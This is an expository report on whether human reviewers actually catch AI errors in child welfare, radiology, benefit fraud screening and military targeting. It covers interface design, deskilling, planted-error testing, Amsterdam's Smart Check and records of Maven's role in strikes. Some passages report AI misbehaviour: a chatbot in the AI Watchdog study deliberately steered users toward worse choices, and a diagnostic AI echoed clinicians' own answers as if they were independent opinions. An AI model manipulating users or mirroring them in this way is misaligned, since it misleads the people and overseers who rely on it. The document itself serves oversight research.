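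A doctor who reviews a prescription renewal may not be much better informed than the AI if both have only the patient's answers and the prescription history. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and compares this with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. Access to the record may matter as much as whether a doctor signs, because neither a doctor nor an AI can catch a dangerous interaction with a drug missing from the information they have.

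### Why there is no comparable evidence for targeting

No military has published a trial like the one in Colorado or MASAI. Secrecy is an obvious reason, since an enemy could learn from the error rates how to deceive the system. But even an army that wanted to publish would find it hard to measure whether its reviewers improve decisions.

To use the error formula, the army would need to know which nominated targets were genuine. The Colorado researchers could check hospital records, and the Swedish researchers could wait two years to see who developed cancer. But after a strike, the evidence may be under rubble in enemy territory, and the people killed can't explain what they were doing there. If a commander rejects a target, the army may never find out whether he was right.

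A randomised trial of human checks on military targeting would be very hard to justify if it gave some civilians weaker protection than others. An army could instead test its analysts on old cases with known answers, although a calm exercise gives only limited evidence of how they would perform during real strikes. Armed forces tend to release figures on how many targets they process, but these can't show whether the people approving the targets make fewer or more mistakes than the software.

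### Conditions that favour complementarity

A reviewer can improve on an AI most easily if she knows something relevant that the AI doesn't. The social workers in Colorado had the new allegation, the hotline workers in Allegheny County had the original records, and the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did better with the patient's history. The Colorado agency deliberately limited the model's information, partly to remind workers that their expertise mattered. This makes sense where the law requires a person to decide, but elsewhere, withholding useful information from an AI just to give the reviewer a role could lead to worse decisions.

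A social worker also needs to know what the AI's output is based on, or she may count the same evidence twice. Suppose she starts out thinking that a child is equally likely to be safe or in danger, and the family's history makes danger four times as likely as safety. The right probability of danger is 80%. If she reads the history and then treats a score based on it as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. In the Colorado trial, workers knew that the score summarised the family's past, and supervisors still remembered this at the end.

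Discussion in a team may help, because one member can point out what another has missed. The evidence for this is thin. Every decision in the Colorado trial involved a team, so Grimon and Mills couldn't compare teams with individuals. Larger teams seemed to reduce some disparities more, but the county didn't assign team sizes at random, and the reduction in harm didn't clearly differ by team size.

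The evidence that people need time is somewhat stronger. The tool's benefits were almost entirely in complex cases, such as those where the team's notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Difficult cases may simply take longer to discuss, so this doesn't prove that more time would improve decisions. But a team with only 20 seconds for each family could not have had those discussions. A 15-minute discussion among five people takes 75 minutes of staff time for one family.

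## Designing the interface, the training and the job

Organisations can decide what reviewers see first, what they must do before accepting an output, and how they spend the rest of their working day. Researchers have tested several of these choices. Most take extra time, and only some have led to better decisions.

### Recording a judgement first

The simplest measure is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has entered her own. This should reduce anchoring, and it leaves a record of what she would have decided alone.

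*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, some of whom recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer didn't lengthen the task, but it seems to have made people more attached to their own view, which helps only when that view is better than the AI's.

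A smaller study found nearly the opposite. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while six other doctors worked with the AI from the start. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in both groups, but the doctors who answered first ended up agreeing with the AI more. Three of the six doctors in the other group were trainees, so answering first may not explain the difference.

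*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, is a larger trial and the best test of whether the AI or the clinician should go first. In it, 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with a system that compared their assessment with the AI's and pointed out where the two differed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with traditional resources. Both orders helped, but putting the clinician first had no visible advantage over putting the AI first.

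One possible reason is that the AI copied the clinicians. The researchers had instructed it to reason independently, but it could see what the clinician had written. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it went second, and in 3% when it went first. A doctor who reads such an answer may mistake a repeat of her own diagnoses for a second opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same danger in its title. A simple remedy is for the software to hide the doctor's and the AI's answers from each other until both have finished.

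### A question before accepting

Designers can also interrupt the reviewer, for example by making her write down why the AI might be wrong. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. People relied less on wrong suggestions than when they just saw the suggestion and an explanation, but they disliked the versions that worked best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also describes this trade-off. Staff who resent having to write down reasons will probably learn to enter a stock phrase.

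More effort doesn't always mean more protection. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people chatted with an AI that tried to steer them towards poor choices, such as a more expensive hotel with a lower rating.

| Help given | Share of steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a written exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat | 53.7% |
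| Warning and a required written answer | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning produced results reliably different from no help. The gap between the two kinds of warning could be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that writing an answer does harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit either. The participants were also consumers facing a manipulative chatbot, which is quite different from a caseworker checking a model that makes mistakes but isn't designed to mislead. A timely warning also needs a second system that detects when the first is going wrong, and a benefits office that had one could use it to correct the model.

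Asking reviewers a question that takes 30 seconds to answer adds 50 minutes to a day of 100 cases, so an office should probably ask it only for decisions that could hurt someone. Reviewers should have to answer it whether they accept or reject the output. Otherwise, agreeing is the easier choice, as it was in the Polish job centres.

### Showing uncertainty

A system can show how likely it is to be right, as a percentage or in words. In theory, the reviewer can then concentrate on the doubtful cases, but this only helps if she knows something that resolves the doubt. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but didn't make their decisions with it more accurate.

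The wording of an AI's answers can affect how much people rely on them. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less and got more questions right, because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

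Displaying uncertainty takes almost no time, but users have to be able to interpret the number. Yorke's experiment with GPT-4o showed how much a raw confidence score can depend on the model's setup. A record of past results is easier to interpret. A caseworker who reads "Of the last 100 flags like this, 30 were right" can see that most of these claimants have done nothing wrong, whereas one who reads "risk score 87" may assume the opposite.

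### Reasons and source evidence

An explanation should help the reviewer spot bad reasoning, but it often just makes the output more persuasive. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in three tasks that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations may lead reviewers to trust an answer they should reject. A system can usually produce some justification even for a wrong answer, and a reviewer may take that justification as a sign of competence. Reading a fluent argument also takes less effort than looking for what it omits. *Who Does What?* cites a study by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), which found that people overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers when they read its explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further without making the answers any better.

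Explanations can raise a caseworker's overall accuracy while making her worse at catching a model's errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 900 of them right. Without explanations, she accepts 85% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so 815 final decisions are correct. With explanations, she accepts 92% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones, so 863 are correct. The office will see this as an improvement, but if her job is to catch the model's errors, she is now doing it worse, because she accepts 65 of the 100 errors instead of 50.

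The effect is sometimes more mixed. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose patients with help from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased.

| Help given | Change in accuracy from 73% unaided |
|---|---|
| Sound AI | +2.9 points |
| Sound AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of an X-ray the model had relied on. Some highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have revealed the bias. Yet clinicians' accuracy fell only slightly less with the explanations than without them, and the difference could be due to chance.

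Explanations help most when they make checking much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people solving mazes relied less on an AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made a mistake easy to see. A caseworker can check a link to a payslip with the wage highlighted in seconds, while a paragraph about "inconsistent earnings patterns" gives her nothing to check. Such links cost money to build, and they reveal only errors that can be confirmed from the documents.

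### A second reader and a limit on caseload

A second reader helps by examining the case without seeing the first reader's answer, so that their mistakes are independent. Barnett and colleagues (2019) pooled diagnoses that doctors had made separately on written cases, without AI, and accuracy rose from 62.5% for one doctor to 85.6% for groups of nine.

Adding a second reader to check an AI's decisions corrects more errors but also introduces more, so the net gain can be small. Suppose an AI gets 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and each reader changes 60% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the right ones. One reader leaves 200 errors and adds 95, for a total of 295. If either of two independent readers can change an output, only 80 of the original errors remain, but the readers add 189, for a total of 269. The second reader doubles the checking work and reduces the total by only 26 errors.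 An office would do better to have a third person settle disagreements, or to use second readers only where a wrong decision would be serious. If both readers see the AI's answer first, they may make the same mistake, reducing the gain further.

A limit on caseload protects the time that all of these measures need. It mostly requires more staff, and few trials seem to have isolated its effect on people reviewing AI. Other industries sometimes set limits without such trials. European aviation rules, for example, normally limit airport X-ray screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing before a break from the images. An office also has to decide how to handle cases above the limit. It could let claims the model would approve go through without review, and where the model would stop a payment, keep paying until someone can review the case.

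### Boredom, autonomy and feedback

A reviewer may stop caring about the work even with a well-designed screen. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had marked student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

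Most participants began by marking every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this impossible, and some felt bored, tired or useless. One who had concentrated on tests to which the AI gave full marks felt bad about only taking points away. Another looked for students who might fail because of an AI error, and had a better experience.

The participants then designed their own interfaces on paper. They grouped unusual answers and borderline fails so that they could start where a person might make a difference. To stop themselves from re-marking everything, some replaced the choice between "accept" and "reject" on each test with a single button to finish the task. One participant suggested reviewing the AI's marking policy instead of individual marks.

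The participants didn't always want more autonomy. They could choose how to check the tests, but this freedom mostly confused them because they didn't know what they were responsible for. One group gave up the option of correcting marks immediately because it tempted them back into marking. Feedback could make the work feel more worthwhile, for instance by showing how many students had passed because of a correction. But Faas and colleagues warn that a count of unchecked tests could overwhelm people or push them into checking everything again.

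The study recorded what 12 people wanted. It didn't measure whether they caught more errors, and nobody tested the paper designs. Removing the "accept" button also means that an AI mark stands unless someone changes it, which turns a human in the loop into a human on the loop. That may be fine for homework, but an agency that has promised to review every refusal can't remove the button, even if doing so would make the job more interesting.

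### Skill loss and the Polish colonoscopy study

Reviewers who use AI every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen. It ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after it was introduced. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of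 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

Romańczyk told Fortune that the result surprised him and speculated that over-reliance on AI was partly to blame (Rogelberg, 2025). But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time.

- Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may have found less.
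- The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, though more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but the groups may have differed in other ways.
- The two centres with the highest rates fell furthest. Some of that could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.
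- The study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, says could significantly affect detection.

Another result casts doubt on the skill-loss explanation. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than the 28.4% they had found without AI in the earlier period. In randomised trials, AI has typically raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit because working with AI had already made the doctors worse without it. Busier clinics or patients with fewer adenomas could have lowered the later detection rates both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

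In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questions whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by looking less actively because they were used to a machine marking things for them.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only this one direct study of skill loss among clinicians. For comparison, the Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI.

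| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Later examinations without AI | On days without AI, while it was still in use on others | After the AI had gone |
| Measure | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% experienced; 31.9% inexperienced |
| Later, without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% experienced; 36.3% inexperienced |

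Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill. But the study could have missed a decline, because three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and the group had over a year of extra practice by then. Together, the two studies justify monitoring for skill loss, but they are not strong enough evidence to assume that it is happening.

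### Practice, rotation and simulation

The most direct way to protect people's skills is regular work without AI, but this can harm patients. Radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI, so a hospital that switched it off for practice could miss some. If radiologists instead read each scan before the AI's marks appear, they get the same practice, and patients still benefit from the software.

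Some skills may need more practice than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and working out what had gone wrong without the automation. A caseworker who only checks flags may similarly remember the benefit rules but lose the habit of noticing what is missing from a file.

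Rotating people between tasks reduces boredom and helps them keep their skills. A caseworker could spend the morning on flagged claims and the afternoon on claims that no model has touched. People who only monitor need to rotate more often, since participants in Mackworth's clock test began to miss signals within half an hour. Each handover takes time, though, and the next person has to learn what is going on.

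Simulation can give people practice with errors they rarely see in real work. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people searching images missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. A hospital could give its staff similar practice using old scans that the AI got wrong.

Armed forces have long relied on this kind of training because they can't practise on real wars. In 1969, after poor results in air combat over Vietnam, the US Navy opened its Top Gun school, where pilots fought mock battles against skilled instructors and then reviewed a detailed account of each fight. The Defense Science Board reported in 2001 that the number of enemy planes the Navy shot down for each plane it lost rose from between two and three to about twelve, while the Air Force, which had no such school at the time, stayed at about two. This wasn't a controlled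 experiment, and equipment and tactics also changed. The method still seems well suited to targeting, where analysts seldom learn whether they were right. The exercises would have to include false alarms, which the Patriot crews' training had neglected.

### An illustrative redesign

The design below is an illustration. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the numbers are invented. In the current version, a benefit reviewer opens a claim and sees "High risk: undeclared wages, 87". She can click "accept" to suspend the payment, or "reject", which opens a box for her reasons. The redesigned version has five steps:

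1. The claim opens with no score or flag. The screen puts the declared earnings beside payroll and bank records, each with its date and a link to the original. Some claims are random ones that the model didn't flag. The reviewer enters "correct", "incorrect" or "can't tell" and selects the document that decided it.
2. The flag appears: "Payroll shows £420 on 14 March that is not on the claim." Below it are the record of similar flags ("30 of the last 100 were right") and a list of what the model couldn't read, such as notes of telephone calls.
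3. She makes her decision and names the evidence for it. The form is the same whether she agrees with the flag or not.
4. If she wants to reduce or stop a payment, a second caseworker reads the claim without seeing her answer or the flag. The claimant keeps getting paid in the meantime. A supervisor settles any disagreement.
5. Each week she sees which of her decisions a later check or an appeal has changed, including cases where she wrongly agreed with the model.

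Because she reads the claim before the flag appears, a false flag about rent can't stop her from noticing a problem with the wages. If the first step takes six minutes, the next two take two minutes in total, and a fifth of claims need a six-minute second reading, each claim takes an average of 9.2 minutes of caseworkers' time. With a limit of 40 claims a day per caseworker, that is just over six hours of a seven-hour day, which leaves 52 minutes for feedback and practice. If the old screen took two minutes per claim, the new process needs between four and five times as many staff. An office that can't afford this could use the full process only for claims where the model proposes a cut. The office would also need to check that the new process catches more errors once it is in use.

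A radiologist can also record her own reading before seeing the AI's, but urgent scans can't wait. If the AI detects a possible bleed in the head, the scan should move to the front of the queue, with the AI's marks hidden until she has entered a quick first reading. If either she or the AI finds a possible bleed, the team can prepare for treatment while a colleague reviews any disagreement. The screen should also list what the software doesn't look for. Otherwise, the absence of a mark could reassure her about a fracture the software wasn't built to detect. Her weekly feedback would come from follow-up scans and final diagnoses, some of which would arrive months later.

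A targeting cell needs larger changes. The first analyst should describe what she sees in a recent image before she sees its label on the map, and a second should do the same separately. After Minab, there is a strong case for showing the date and origin of every record. The screen should also show when two reports come from one source. The commander should see where the analysts disagree, without software blending their views into a single score, and a nomination that runs out of time should lapse instead of going ahead. A crew with seconds to stop a missile can do none of this and can exercise judgement only beforehand. The targeting cell would also have to get most of its feedback from exercises built on old cases, including some in which the map labels a school as a barracks.

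## Testing whether oversight works

An office that redesigns its reviews still has to find out whether reviewers catch the system's errors. The share of outputs that reviewers override is the easiest number to collect, because software can log it automatically, but on its own it is very weak evidence of whether they catch errors.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 95% of them right. Two reviewers each check all 10,000 and override 5%.

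| | Reviewer who finds every error | Reviewer who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 500 | 500 |
| AI errors corrected | 500 | 25 |
| AI errors left in place | 0 | 475 |
| Right outputs changed | 0 | 475 |
| Final errors | 0 | 950 |

The second reviewer catches one error in twenty and nearly doubles the error rate, but a supervisor who sees only the override log can't tell the two reviewers apart. An override target wouldn't help, because a reviewer could meet a 5% target by rejecting every twentieth output. A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating, since it may mean the model has changed or staff have stopped reading the files.

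The joint error formula needs the correct and wrong override rates separately. To measure either, somebody has to establish which outputs were wrong.

### Planted errors

The most direct test is to put cases with known answers into the reviewer's ordinary queue. An office could do it as follows:

1. Collect old cases in which the AI was wrong and a later investigation established the right answer. Real errors are better than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot.
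2. Add old cases in which the AI was right, so that the test also measures wrong overrides.
3. Remove personal details and mix the cases into the queue at random. Staff should know that the office does this, but not which cases it has planted.
4. Block any decision on a planted case from taking effect, and give the reviewer the right answer afterwards.
5. Count the wrong outputs and the right outputs that she changed.

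Airports have used a version of this for decades. Software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags, and the screener learns straight away whether the weapon was real.

Small tests are very imprecise. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with the result.

| Planted errors caught | Share caught | True rate could plausibly be |
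|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 79% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |

A reviewer who catches 7 of 10 planted errors may be excellent or may miss most errors. Even 100 planted errors leave a range of almost 20 percentage points for the reviewer's true catch rate, and narrowing it to 10 points would take about 320. If a caseworker handles 40 claims a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, she needs 125 working days to see 100 of them. The office could plant errors more often, but people find errors more easily when errors are common, so the test would probably overstate how many she catches in normal work. Pooling a whole team's results gives a usable average sooner, though it can hide one person who accepts everything.

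### When a planted error could hurt someone

Testing with a copy of an old claim under a made-up name takes staff time, but no claimant can lose money over it. Attaching a false recommendation to a real person's current claim is riskier, because she could lose her payment if the block in step 4 failed. Using a real claim makes the test slightly more realistic, but that hardly justifies a risk she never agreed to take.

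A hospital can test a radiologist by adding old scans to the routine list, but these shouldn't delay emergencies. Ten planted scans at three minutes each would delay the patients behind them by half an hour. It would be much harder to defend hiding a correct AI mark on a real patient's scan to see whether the radiologist finds a bleed unaided, even if a colleague stood ready to step in. Refusing to test is also risky, because the hospital may be relying on a check that catches almost no errors.

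In live targeting, a target nomination planted as a test could kill people if one safeguard failed. Officers who expected tests might also dismiss a real warning as another test. Armed forces can instead run old cases through the same screens during exercises, though people are probably more careful when they know it is an exercise. For live nominations, a second independent review is a better test because it adds protection.

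How managers use the results also matters to staff. It would be unfair to discipline a caseworker for missing three of ten planted errors, because with so small a sample, the share of errors she catches in the long run could still be above 90%.

### Checking real decisions

Planted cases only test reviewers on errors the office already knows about. To find other errors that reviewers are missing, the office can have a second person decide a sample of real cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. A third person settles disagreements.

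The sample has to include cases in which the first reviewer agreed with the AI, because those cases contain the errors she missed. Suppose she overrode 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no outputs. The office rechecks 200 of these overrides and finds that 124 were justified, then rechecks 200 of her 9,500 agreements and finds that four were wrong. Scaling up these results gives about 310 AI errors that she corrected and about 190 that she missed, so her correct override rate is about 62% (310 of 500).

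Four errors are too few for a precise estimate. The true share of wrong agreements could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, so she may have missed between 50 and 480 errors. Her correct override rate could then be anywhere from 39% to 86%, even if the figure for justified overrides were exact. The office should therefore spend most of its second reviews on agreements.

Both reviewers may rely on the same outdated record, so evidence from outside the process, like the hospital records in the Colorado trial, is better when it exists.

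Neither method covers cases that the AI never sent to a reviewer, so the office also needs to check a random sample of unflagged cases. If it checked 1,000 of the 90,000 unflagged claims in the earlier example and found 32 errors, it could estimate that the AI had missed roughly 2,000 to 4,000 in total. That estimate is precise enough to show whether the model has a serious problem.

### Testing before launch

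In a shadow run, the AI scores real cases, but staff decide them without seeing the scores. The office can then compare the scores with the staff's decisions before the AI affects anyone. A shadow run can't show how reviewers will respond to the AI's advice, so the office needs a separate trial in which reviewers see it.

Yorke, who analysed 37 British and EU policy documents, found that a UK testing framework recommends testing override mechanisms, the rules for handing cases to a person, and whether non-technical users can spot invented content, bias and irrelevant answers. The framework's illustrative pass mark is that reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. This is a reasonable test of an AI only if the reviewers are good at rejecting bad outputs, because careless reviewers could accept more than 80% even if many of the outputs were bad.

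An office should also compare outcomes across groups at each step, including whom the AI flags, whose wrong flags the reviewers clear and who loses money in the end. Amsterdam's experience shows that the result can depend heavily on which measure is used and when it is taken.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application for irregularities and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of real problems.

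Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that is easier to inspect than most. It scored each application using 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department.

People still made the decisions after that. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, one employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, another investigated it and a third made the final decision. The city planned instructions and training on automation bias. Staff could also refer applications that the model hadn't flagged.

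The first test was close to a shadow run. The city applied the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and it wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city had also measured its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

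Whether the original model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and by how much, depended on the definition of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

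Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. If the true share of problem applications differs between groups, an imperfect model can't equalise all four. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. The choice is defensible but political, and several councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

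To correct the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones, and they did the reverse for the rest. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal averages could still hide unfair treatment of smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

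A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already asked the city to stop. It argued that using an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023, in which the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. The pilot led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the model was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

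Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have meant fewer flags, but it might not have fixed the new bias. Some of that bias could have been chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the rate for women would also have been about 22% higher. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from 1 percentage point lower for women to 5 points higher.

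The accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse is right, the comparison with caseworkers relies on earlier data.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing but accepted that the city couldn't "definitely" rule out discrimination. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

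The pilot worked as a test of the model, because the city found the problems early and acted on them, but it was an incomplete test of oversight. A flag counted as wrong only if staff judged it wrong, and the employee checking a flagged application presumably knew the model had flagged it. If she accepted a bad flag out of automation bias, the model's score would have improved. A blind second review could have revealed such errors.

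The city also went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times. Withdrawing a model that performed no better than staff was reasonable, but the staff needed the same scrutiny.

### What a decision record needs

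These tests measure average performance. When one decision goes wrong, someone has to reconstruct it from what the organisation kept at the time.

| What to keep | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| The data as the reviewer saw them, with dates and sources | Whether the file was already wrong |
| The model's version, settings and threshold | Which system produced the output |
| The recommendation, with any score or explanation on the screen | What the reviewer accepted or rejected |
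| When she opened and closed the case, and which documents she opened | Whether she could have checked the output |
| Her decision and reasons, including any view she recorded first | Whether the AI changed her mind |

An organisation can't replace a missing output by running the model again. When Yorke gave GPT-4o the same 1,200 questions five times with the same settings, 5.4% of the questions received a different label at least once. Yorke did these runs five months after the main experiment and used a general model name that didn't fix the version, so the model may have changed in between. Yorke had also lost the original raw outputs when someone deleted the cloud storage that held them. Amsterdam also couldn't reproduce its own division of the data into training and test cases when it reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse.

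A time log can show that a caseworker closed a file after 20 seconds, which rules out a long review, but a file left open for half an hour may only mean that she went to lunch. Written reasons can be stock phrases or justifications added after the decision. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but these may record what the software did without recording what the reviewer read.

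### Strikes that the US military can't trace to AI

In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Project Maven's computer vision had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car when a strike hit it.

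A Central Command spokesperson said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. The second statement weakens the first, because an investigation without records of AI use would find no indication of it whether or not AI was used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and reports that the assessments haven't examined the technology used to select targets.

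The information may still exist, because Maven's software records approvals and a spokesperson may not have access to classified logs. The US agency that runs Maven's image analysis has also introduced a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If that label stayed with the intelligence into the target file, an investigator could answer the question quickly. The answer matters because Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain, according to Airwars.

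During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, American forces hit a vehicle in the Syrian village of Barisha, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, and the military rejected his claim. Maven's role became public only in 2026, when the journalist Katrina Manson revealed in a book that Maven had detected the vehicle after people had missed it, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The number of strikes that Maven has supported is still classified. Shabibi finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but outsiders can't isolate its effect there without knowing which strikes it supported.

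Accounts of the strike on the school in Minab have also shifted. In March 2026, former officials blamed human analysts for missing changes in satellite images (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). By September, Pentagon investigators had reportedly found that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a Hindustan Times summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

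Both accounts could be true. Analysts may have let the record go out of date, and other staff may have assumed the software would detect this. A log of the checks Maven ran on the school's record, and of what each person opened, would help establish whether staff relied on a check that never happened. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it remains unclear whether anyone began the optional human vetting of the intelligence behind a target.

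The HALO Act, a Senate bill introduced in June 2026, would require the Pentagon to keep records of decision-making and target selection for later review, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. To answer the question about al-Rawi's death, reviewers would need a record that identifies the software and its output as well as the commander who approved the strike.

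## Reasons, appeals and redress for the people affected

When a parent's child benefit stops because a travel record wrongly shows that she has left the country for good, she knows the record is wrong. But the official who stopped the payment may never find out unless she can reach someone with the power to restart it. An appeal protects her and gives the office facts that neither the system nor the reviewer had.

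The three benefit systems described below matched records and applied fixed rules, so they didn't need machine learning. But people trying to correct a more sophisticated model could run into the same obstacles.

### What an appeal needs

For an appeal to correct a mistake, the affected person needs six things:

- Notice of the decision, early enough to respond. A letter sent to an old address doesn't count for much.
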